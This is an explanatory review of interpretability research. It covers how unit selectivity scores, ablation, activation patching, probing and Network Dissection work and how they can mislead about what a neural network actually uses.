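# Selectivity and single-method evidence in interpretability research: how reliable they are and how to combine tests

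## What selectivity measures, and what it means for a model to use a unit

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. A neural network calculates in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, computes weighted sums of them using weights set by training, and passes the results on. The numbers computed for a particular input are called activations, and a unit is a component whose activation researchers can measure and compare across inputs. In a simple network, a unit is one artificial neuron. In a convolutional network, long used for images, it is usually a feature map, which is one small pattern detector applied at every position in the image. Researchers studying language models often work with larger components, such as attention heads, which carry information from one word to another.

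What a unit responds to and whether the network's output depends on it are separate questions. Researchers can answer the first by showing the network many inputs and recording which ones raise the unit's activation, but the second requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes. A unit that is active for cats may have no effect on the network's decision about cats. Inferring a unit's role from its responses has a long history in neuroscience, where recording from single cells was the standard first approach to studying the nervous system. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) note that researchers often use a unit's selectivity to explain what a network is doing. They trained networks to be more or less selective to test whether this was justified.

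### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a selectivity index from systems neuroscience to deep networks. They ran a test set through the network, averaged each unit's activation over the pictures of each class, and compared the class with the highest average against all the rest. With M for the highest class mean and R for the mean over the other classes, the index is

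SI = (M − R) / (M + R)

A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has an SI of 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8. A unit that averages 0.5 on cats and 0.4 on everything else has an SI of 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. An SI of 0 means that the unit's average activity is the same for every class, and an SI of 1 means that it is active for only one class. The SI stays between 0 and 1 because these networks set negative activations to zero. Leavitt and Morcos add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the formula doesn't divide zero by zero for a unit that never activates.

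The index measures how far a unit's response to one class stands out from its response to the others, so it can miss other information the unit carries about the input. In a network with ten classes, for example, a unit might average 0.9 on five classes and 0.1 on the other five. That unit separates the two groups, but its SI is only about 0.33 because four of the nine remaining classes activate it as much as the top one does. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this limit and repeated their analyses with mutual information, which also captures information about several classes at once.

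### A network of three units

A very small example is enough to pull response and role apart. Suppose a network has three units, A, B and C, and computes

y = A − B + 0 × C

The network answers "cat" when y exceeds 0.5. Unit A is 5 for cats and 4 for other pictures. Unit B is always 4. Unit C is 1 for cats and 0 for other pictures. For a cat, y = 5 − 4 = 1, and for any other picture, y = 4 − 4 = 0, so the network is always right.

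C has the highest possible SI, (1 − 0) / (1 + 0) = 1, but it has no effect on the output because the network multiplies it by zero. A has an SI of (5 − 4) / (5 + 4), about 0.11, and determines every answer. B has an SI of 0. Ranking the units by selectivity would therefore put the only unit with no effect at the top.

Ablating a unit means removing its contribution by overwriting its activation while the rest of the network runs as usual. The types of ablation differ in the value they write. Zero ablation writes a 0, mean ablation writes the unit's average activation over some set of inputs, and resample ablation writes the unit's activation on another input, drawn at random. If half of the pictures show cats, the three units behave as follows.

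| Unit | SI | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | "not cat" for every picture | "not cat" for every picture | the right answer half the time |
| B | 0 | "cat" for every picture | no change | no change |
| C | 1 | no change | no change | no change |

All three methods agree about A and C but disagree about B. Setting B to zero makes y equal to 5 or 4, far above the threshold, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. Setting B to its mean, which is 4, changes nothing.

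Does the network use B? The sum needs a 4 in that position, but any constant 4 would do, and B carries no information about the picture. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation can do harm. Deletion removes information about the input that later steps needed. Spoofing inserts a replacement value that pushes later steps into a state that belongs to some other input, or to no input the network met in training. Because B carries no information about the picture, zeroing it deletes nothing, and all of the damage is spoofing.

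Their own method, optimal ablation, replaces a unit with whichever constant gives the network the lowest loss (its error score). No input-independent replacement can do less damage, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average over constants, and the best constant is at least as good as the average. Replacing B with the constant 4 leaves every answer unchanged. No constant works for A, because with A fixed the network gives the same answer to every picture and is wrong on half of them. By this measure A matters and B does not, which seems right if the question is where the network stores information about the picture. But B matters a good deal if the question is which parts an engineer could delete outright, since something else would have to supply the 4.

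Zero has no special meaning for most units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value for the model. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes an exception for units whose resting value is zero, such as the features of sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions). In the toy network, subtracting 4 from both A and B leaves y the same for every picture. But A is now 1 for cats and 0 otherwise, so its SI rises from 0.11 to 1, and B is now always 0, so zero ablation of B has no effect. Both the index and the effect of zero ablation therefore depend on where a unit's scale starts. In trained networks, however, ablating to the mean can do more damage than ablating to zero, as Morcos and colleagues found in their image classifiers.

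### Patching, necessity and sufficiency

Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activation with its saved Louvre value. If the scores for the next word move from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries some information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest.

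The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can identify. Both prompts are in English and both state where a landmark is, so a component that responds only to the language or sentence type has much the same value in both runs, and patching it has little effect. Swapping in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would pick out components that respond to the language. Zero and mean ablation can't be targeted this way, because they remove everything a component carries at once.

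Patching can run in two directions. Copying activations from a run without the behaviour into a run that has it, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, is a test of necessity: does the behaviour fail when the component's normal contribution is gone? Copying from a run that has the behaviour into one that lacks it, or denoising, is a test of sufficiency: is the component's activation enough to produce the behaviour in that setting? (Noising is close kin to resample ablation, and some papers use the names interchangeably. The difference lies in whether the researcher picks the other input or draws it at random.)

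In the toy network, A passes both tests. Patching its non-cat value of 4 into a cat run changes the answer to "not cat", and patching its cat value of 5 into a non-cat run changes the answer to "cat". Patching B or C doesn't change the answer in either direction. However, sufficiency always depends on the rest of the run. The 5 produces "cat" only because B is 4, and the same patch would fail if B were 5.

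A component can also be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, or the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that turns on only if two earlier components are both on. Each of the two is necessary, since corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but neither is sufficient, since restoring one leaves the other corrupted. If the later component instead turns on when either earlier one is on, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. A researcher who only corrupts components one at a time would miss both earlier components in the second case, and one who only restores them one at a time would miss both in the first. Language models contain this kind of redundancy, including backup components that become more active when another component is ablated.

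### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a hierarchy that interpretability researchers have since adopted. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sets out three levels:

- Association asks what one observation reveals about another, as when a symptom points to a disease. In symbols it is P(y | x), the probability of y given that we see x.
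- Intervention asks what happens if we act: will my headache go if I take aspirin? Its symbol is P(y | do(x)), where "do" marks that someone set x by hand.
- A counterfactual looks back at a particular case. I took the aspirin and the headache went, but would it have gone anyway?

Evidence from one level can answer questions at that level or below, but not above it. More precisely, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that, for almost all causal systems, data from a lower level do not determine the answers to higher-level questions.

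In the toy network, the answer is always "cat" when C is 1, so P("cat" | C = 1) is 1. If we force C to 1 on every picture, the network still answers "cat" only for the cats, so P("cat" | do(C = 1)) is one half. C is perfectly associated with the answer but has no effect on it, because the picture drives both C and A. Suppose a second network has the same three units but computes y = C and ignores A and B. Since A − B equals C for every picture, the two networks have identical activations and outputs. Recordings therefore can't distinguish them, however many we collect, but ablating C can, because it changes only the second network's output.

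Response selectivity therefore provides evidence at the level of association, as does probing, in which researchers train a small classifier (a probe) to read a property from a network's activations. Ablation and patching provide evidence at the level of intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this distinction to refusal, which is when a language model declines a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

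One reason to keep counterfactuals separate from interventions is that averages can hide changes in individual answers. Resampling unit A across a set of pictures that is half cats leaves the share of "cat" answers at one half, even though it flips the answer for half of the pictures.

Researchers disagree about whether ablation and patching ever reach the counterfactual level. Joshi and colleagues argue that they mostly do not. A counterfactual in Pearl's sense requires three steps: inferring the background conditions behind what actually happened, changing one variable, and working out the result with those conditions held fixed. They argue that patching changes the variable but lacks the causal model needed for the other two steps. On their view, even a claim that a unit is necessary for a given input is counterfactual, so an average effect cannot settle it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation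 From Language Models* (2024) likewise places most interventions on a model's internal representations at Pearl's second level.

A good reply is that Pearl's barrier exists because nobody can give a patient a drug, then rewind and withhold it, whereas researchers can rerun a neural network on the same input with and without an intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats the network's own computation as the causal model, with the input as the background condition and the activations as variables that follow from it. Bareinboim and colleagues accept that anyone who has the mechanisms can compute causal answers directly, and *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that answering counterfactual queries about a language model requires only access to the model.

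Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear whether a counterfactual is about a unit's value or about a concept. We can answer "Would this output have differed if this unit had been 4?" exactly by running the same input again with the unit set to 4 and any random draws unchanged. The question "Would it have differed if the model had not represented honesty?" has no such exact answer, because nothing in the weights specifies which activations amount to honesty. The warning from Joshi and colleagues applies most strongly to counterfactual claims about concepts, which many interpretability papers make.

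### Three meanings of "selectivity"

"Selectivity" has two further technical uses in this literature, and a high score in one sense implies nothing about the others. Response selectivity, which the class selectivity index measures, is a property of a unit. Probe selectivity is a property of a probe, and intervention selectivity is a property of an edit to the network.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced probe selectivity because a powerful enough probe can learn a task even if the network doesn't represent the relevant information. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. Probe selectivity is accuracy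 on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the second probe learned random tags almost as well as parts of speech, its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents than the linear probe's.

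Intervention selectivity is the degree to which an edit to a model's activations changes only the property it targets. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb should agree with "boy". Suppose an edit is meant to switch the subject from singular to plural. Separately trained probes then measure the edit's completeness (whether the subject now reads as plural) and its selectivity (whether the reading for "keys" has stayed the same). An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but useless, so the paper combines the two scores in a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

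Canby and colleagues warn in a footnote that their selectivity differs from Hewitt and Liang's. Hewitt and Liang's control task also does not carry over to interventions, and *Amnesic Probing* (2020) explains why. A probe solves the control task by memorising words, so erasing the information it relies on erases the model's ability to tell words apart. Because the model's only task is to predict words, this edit is not a neutral baseline for one that removes a grammatical feature.

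## The early case for selective neurons, and how the scores can mislead

In the late 1950s the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed cats circles of light and dark while recording from single cells in the visual cortex, and the cells stayed silent. *The life of the cortical column* describes the breakthrough in 1958, when, after hours on one cell, Hubel and Wiesel slid a black dot into their instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun". *Wider Than the Sky* recounts that cells in this area respond to lines, particularly lines at specific angles.

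In 1972 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that perception comes from a fairly small number of active neurons in a very large, mostly silent population (quoted in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*). The nickname for the extreme form of this idea, "grandmother cells", began as a joke. According to *The Value of Failure in Science*, Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969 about a fictional surgeon who cut out the brain cells that encoded a patient's mother and then moved on to the grandmother cells.

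In 2005, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues found something close to a grandmother cell, which they described in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, in epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. One cell fired for seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not for 80 pictures of other people and places, according to *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices*.

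The label "Jennifer Aniston neuron" fits the cell only roughly. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the cell did not fire when Aniston was shown next to Brad Pitt, and that it did fire for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. The response to Kudrow also conflicts with Nautilus's description of the cell as responding to Aniston's character in the show. The choice of pictures also limits what researchers can conclude about cells that don't respond. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* describes 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, and notes that any of the unresponsive units might have done the same if the researchers had shown the right concept.

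*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* proposes that an assembly of cells, rather than a single concept cell, represents each concept, and that a picture and a spoken name activate different parts of the assembly.

### Selective units in trained networks

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a network could develop selective neurons from unlabelled images. They trained a network with a billion connections, mainly to reconstruct 10 million frames from YouTube videos. They then tested every neuron as a face detector on 37,000 pictures, of which 13,026 showed a face. For each neuron, they tried 20 activation thresholds and kept the best accuracy. The best neuron reached 81.7% for faces, and the best one for cats reached about 75% on a similar test. Always answering "no" scores 64.8% on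 either test.

Choosing the best neuron and threshold on the same pictures that supply the final score inflates the result, and this problem also affects work on language-model neurons. Le and colleagues ran a good check by repeating the search in an untrained copy of the network. It gave 67.0% for faces and 66.0% for cats, so selection alone seems to add only a point or two. When they removed pictures with faces from the training data, the best face neuron fell to 72.5%. The selectivity was therefore real, and it came from the training data. They didn't intervene on any neuron, so the experiment doesn't show whether later layers used it.

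In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a convolutional network to name the scene in a photograph, such as a bedroom or an art gallery, and looked for units that detected objects. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most and isolated the region of each image that drove the response. Crowd workers named the common theme and marked the images that didn't fit. A unit's precision is the share of the 60 that fit. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. In the last convolutional stage, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, including 15 that responded to buildings and 6 that responded to different kinds of lamp.

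Zhou and colleagues also had evidence that objects matter to the network's answers. They deleted regions from bedroom pictures for as long as the network still answered "bedroom", and the bed remained in 87% of cases. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object is for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it is (0.54). However, deleting a bed from a picture changes the activation of every unit that responds to any part of the bed. The deletion experiment therefore links beds to the answer but doesn't show that any particular unit contributes to it.

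The most persuasive early example came from a network trained on text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a simple classifier to predict from these units whether a review was positive, and noticed that one unit tracked sentiment. On a standard set of film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. The unit's activations across the set had two clearly separated peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive.

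The other 4,095 units add little once the classifier has the sentiment unit. Radford and colleagues inferred that almost all of the model's information about sentiment is in that one unit, but the other units would also add little if many of them carried the same information.

Besides recording the unit, they held it at +1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. The reviews were mostly positive at +1 and mostly negative at −1, though some of the negative ones still contained positive sentences. This is evidence that changing the unit is enough to shift the text's sentiment. It doesn't show whether the model needs the unit, which later researchers tested by ablating it.

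### How Network Dissection labels a unit

Having people inspect every unit is slow. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling with a large set of images in which people had already marked 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels outline the concept pixel by pixel. The procedure for each unit has five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map, which is a grid of its activations at each position in the image.
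2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are either marked or labelled, with both counts summed over the images. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
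5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, provided that the IoU is above 0.04.

An IoU of 0.04 requires little overlap. If the unit marks 1,000 pixels and the concept covers 1,000, they need to share only 77, since 77 / 1,923 is just over 0.04. But the fixed threshold in step 2 makes high scores impossible for common concepts. Suppose sky fills a tenth of all pixels. A unit that marks 0.5% of pixels, every one of them sky, has an IoU of 0.005 / 0.1 = 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that other IoU cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

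Raters also judged whether the labels described the image regions that most activated each unit. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the labels written by people. Some of the gap arises because the method can only assign concepts from its list. Other cases are ambiguous. For example, people labelled one unit "windows" and Network Dissection gave it the texture label "chequered", and both descriptions fit the images.

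The paper's best-known experiment tested whether single units are more interpretable than random mixtures of units. An earlier study had found no difference. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures that together held exactly the same information, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer follow-up, also concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than arbitrary directions. This is good evidence that training lines concepts up with individual units.

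The same experiment also shows that the number of detectors is a poor guide to what a network does. If the next layer first undoes the mixing, the altered network gives exactly the same answers as the original, with 80% fewer detectors. Ordinary training choices can have a similar effect. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors but left accuracy about the same (50.5%, against 50.0% without it).

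### One unit, several scores

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whether a unit is selective depending on the score they use, even without asking what the network uses. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several scores to the same units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They examined 2,239 units in its last hidden layer, and 1,487 scored above 0.9 on the class selectivity index. Only 14 scored above 0.9 on precision, which they defined as the largest share of a unit's top 60 images that belong to one class.

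One unit in an earlier layer looks like a monarch butterfly detector on both scores. Its precision is 0.98, because 59 of its top 60 images are monarchs, and its selectivity index is 0.92. But the test set contained 1,241 monarchs, so the top 60 include only about 5% of them. The rest are spread over the unit's whole range, and 72 don't activate it at all. The top 60 are also less than 0.01% of the 721,536 test images. High precision means that nearly all of the unit's strongest activations come from monarchs, but it doesn't measure how the unit responds to most monarchs.

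The index also misleads because this unit is at zero for most images, which makes its average over the other classes tiny. A value of 0.92 means that the average for monarchs is 24 times the average for everything else. Many non-monarch images can still activate the unit strongly without raising the second average much, because that average includes hundreds of thousands of zeros.

Gale and colleagues therefore prefer scores from signal detection, which count both the monarchs a unit misses and the other images it wrongly accepts. One of these, informedness, is the share of monarchs above a threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. The butterfly unit scores 0.82 at its best threshold, even though almost all the images above that threshold are not monarchs. This is largely because monarchs are rare in the dataset. For example, accepting 94% of monarchs and rejecting 88% of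 other images would also give 0.82, but the accepted images would include about 1,170 monarchs and 86,000 others. A unit that raises the odds of a monarch this much isn't a monarch detector in the ordinary sense, but it could still be useful to later layers, which combine it with many other units.

The scores can even disagree about which concept a unit responds to. Gale and colleagues generated synthetic images that strongly activate a given unit and asked people what they saw. For one unit people answered "dogs", and the real photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". They also checked the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. None reached the 75% precision that Zhou and colleagues had required, and one had a precision of zero. (The comparison is a little unfair to Network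 Dissection, which asks where in an image a unit responds, whereas precision here asks which class the whole image belongs to.)

Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, though they concede that how selective a "detector" must be is a matter of terminology. Their more important finding is that no unit ranked more than 8% of a class's images above every image from the other classes.

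### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The concept a neuron appears to represent can also change with the data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a widely used language model from 2018 with a standard method. They sorted a collection of sentences by how strongly each activated a chosen neuron, then read the top ten. For neuron 221 in the final layer, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. In the examples the paper gives from novels, a character takes an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

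To find out how common this was, they ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four collections (Quora, two samples of Wikipedia, and novels). Pairs of annotators then looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. Some sets contained top-activating sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some contained top-activating sentences for a random direction (a random weighted mixture of neurons), and some contained sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top-activating or random.

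| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Sentences drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

Random sets rarely had a pattern, so the patterns were not purely imagined. But they usually changed from one collection to another, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four.

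Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of the model's activations. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction come from a different place for each collection. Within a region, sentences with similar content lie close together, so a few from the edge will often share a theme whatever the direction means. The annotators also contributed, finding between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction depending on the person.

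Some patterns did hold across collections. The researchers sorted each collection into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each band. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, but it did so in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. Chance alone would produce a steady trend in one collection 1.7% of the time and in all four almost never, so these stable pairs are probably genuine, though they are a small fraction of what a researcher with one collection would have found.

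In this experiment random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, whereas random mixing destroyed most of the detectors that Bau and colleagues had found. The two studies used different networks and different standards of evidence. Network Dissection requires a unit to match labelled regions across a whole dataset. The BERT study counted a pattern when as few as three of ten sentences shared a property, which is too loose a test to tell a neuron from a random direction.

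### Why researchers still measure selectivity

Measuring selectivity takes little compute. Network Dissection scores every unit in a layer against every concept in one pass over the labelled images, without further training or changes to the network. An intervention must be repeated for each unit or group of units, so in a large network researchers need a way to choose which units to test first.

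Selectivity also sometimes identifies good candidates. Researchers first noticed the sentiment unit because of what it responded to, and it then passed an intervention test. Even Gale and colleagues cite an ablation study in which removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the matching classes more than recognition of other classes. Several of the problems above are also easy to reduce. Researchers can plot a unit's full range of activations instead of its top examples, repeat the analysis on other datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, and include random directions as a control.

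### Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

Nobody has the right answer to check an explanation of a trained network or a brain against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers, and used the start-up of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

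| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing the wiring diagram | Groups of transistors with similar connections, some with recognisable jobs | How the groups work together to compute; the chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Lesions (disabling one transistor at a time) | 1,565 transistors had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games; some stopped only one game | No transistor is specific to a game; they carry out simple operations such as addition |
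| Tuning curves | A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on screen | The tuned examples had no direct role in setting that brightness |
| Correlations between transistors | Weak links between pairs, but strong coordination overall | What the coordination was for |
| Average activity by region | Rhythms specific to each region, similar to those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
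| Granger causality (whether one region's past helps predict another's future) | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, where results are stored | The accumulator's influence back on the registers in Pitfall; it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently |
| Reducing all activity to a few components | Components that matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the processor handles information |

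Inferring a transistor's role from its tuning is the same mistake as inferring a unit's role from its selectivity. Jonas and Kording suspect that the tuned transistors were responding to differences between stages of the game, which also changed the screen's brightness.

The lesion result is more troubling, because a lesion is an intervention. Some transistors are necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games. Still, calling one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" is a mistake, because it might be part of an adding circuit that only Donkey Kong needs during start-up. The apparent specialisation would probably disappear with more games. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, because they could then have traced a failure to that operation.

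They also warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains, and the same caution applies to trained networks. A processor runs its games as software, so none of its transistors could have been specific to Donkey Kong. Training stores a network's task in its weights, so a unit can come to do a recognisable part of that task.

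## Testing selective neurons in image networks by ablation and retraining

The direct way to test whether a network uses its selective units is to remove them and check its errors. Morcos and colleagues did this in 2018 for three image classifiers. The smallest had two hidden layers and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The second was an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and the third was a 50-layer network for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

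They set one unit at a time to zero, recorded how much the network's loss on test images rose, and compared the rise with the unit's class selectivity index (SI). If the network relied mainly on selective units, removing units with a higher SI would raise the loss more. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in the later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than the others.

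Morcos and colleagues also asked whether networks that do well on new images rely less on single units. They trained networks with different fractions of the image labels shuffled, which forces a network to memorise those labels because there is no pattern to learn. They then ablated more and more units in random order. All the networks started at close to 100% accuracy on their training images, but the ones that had memorised labels lost accuracy sooner. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained with correct labels, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

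Because the order of ablation was random, these results show how much networks rely on units in general, not on selective ones. The link to selectivity comes from networks trained with batch normalisation, which withstood ablation better and had less selective units, though each unit carried more information about the classes overall. Morcos and colleagues took this as a sign that highly selective units might even harm a network. But batch normalisation changes much about training besides selectivity, so the comparison can't show which change made the networks more robust.

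### Damage to particular classes

A few months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), including three of the creators of Network Dissection, repeated the single-unit ablations and measured accuracy on each class separately. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* describes a unit that responds to beds in a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

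Overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so it hides losses like these. Youth hostels and bedrooms together lost 38 points, which lowers an average over 365 classes by only 0.1 points. If removing a unit lowered every class's accuracy by one point, the average would also fall by one point, and the unit would look five times as important as the bed unit. A unit that matters to only one or two classes can hardly look important on this measure, however much those classes depend on it.

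This explains how both papers can be right. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that ablating more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but it did more damage to whichever class suffered most. A high SI is a poor guide to the network's total loss, which Morcos and colleagues had measured, but a much better guide to whether some class will suffer.

The largest drop among 365 classes can overstate a unit's importance, because with only 200 test images per class, a few classes will drop by chance. Zhou and colleagues had a suitable control for this. They ablated random mixtures of a layer's units instead of single units, and the worst-hit class lost less accuracy. They also trained a classifier on units from three copies of the network to predict the worst-hit class from a unit's selectivity for each class. On two other copies, it was right for 38% of the units. Labels from Network Dissection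 predicted the class about as well. This is a good result with 365 classes to choose from, but a researcher who inferred a unit's role this way would still be wrong for most units.

Recognizing a class usually depends on several units. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a class, accuracy on that class fell by 28 points on average, and when they removed ten, it fell by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference.

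### Interventions on labelled units

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, combined ablation with the labels from Network Dissection. They removed units from the 512-unit last convolutional layer of a scene classifier and measured how accurately the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others, where guessing would be 50% accurate. For ski resorts, the four units whose removal reduced accuracy most had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree.

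| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left accuracy on that class at 53.0% on average, close to guessing. The ranking used training images and the accuracy scores used separate ones, so the result isn't biased by choosing and testing units on the same images.

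The labels fit what a person would expect of a ski resort. But Bau and colleagues chose these units by how much damage removing them did, and looked at the labels afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that important units can have sensible labels, but not that someone starting from the label "snow" would have found a unit that matters.

Their second experiment did start from the labels. It used a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture, in this case of a church. They chose the units that best overlapped with trees in the finished pictures as candidate tree units. Zeroing the top 20 reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures and left buildings unchanged. Where a tree had hidden part of a church, the generator filled in walls and windows. Forcing 20 door units on added doors to buildings, most easily where there was already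 a window, but almost never added one to a tree or the sky.

This result is some of the best evidence that a unit's label can predict what it does, but it is incomplete because nearly half the tree area remained after ablation. In a generator for kitchens, a unit that was usually active when the network generated large windows was sometimes inactive when it generated one, so other units must be able to produce windows.

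### Comparing units within a layer

Morcos and colleagues pooled units from different layers for some of their correlations. Amjad, Liu and Geiger argue that this can reverse the result, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 10 and 12 points respectively. Two units in a later layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 3 points. The more selective unit matters more within each layer, but when all four are pooled, the more selective units seem to matter less.

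Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, looked for this pattern in small networks without convolutions, training 35 to 50 copies for each setting. They ranked the neurons by selectivity and by mutual information with the class, then removed them cumulatively, because removing a single neuron often has no effect when others can compensate for it. When they ranked a whole network at once, removing the neurons with the least information about the class did more harm than removing neurons at random. These low-ranked neurons were mostly in the first layer, which extracts general features that all later neurons depend on. When they ranked each layer separately, the informative and selective neurons were generally the important ones. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, about 70 neurons were active. Removing them destroyed the network's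 ability to classify, while removing all the others had a negligible effect.

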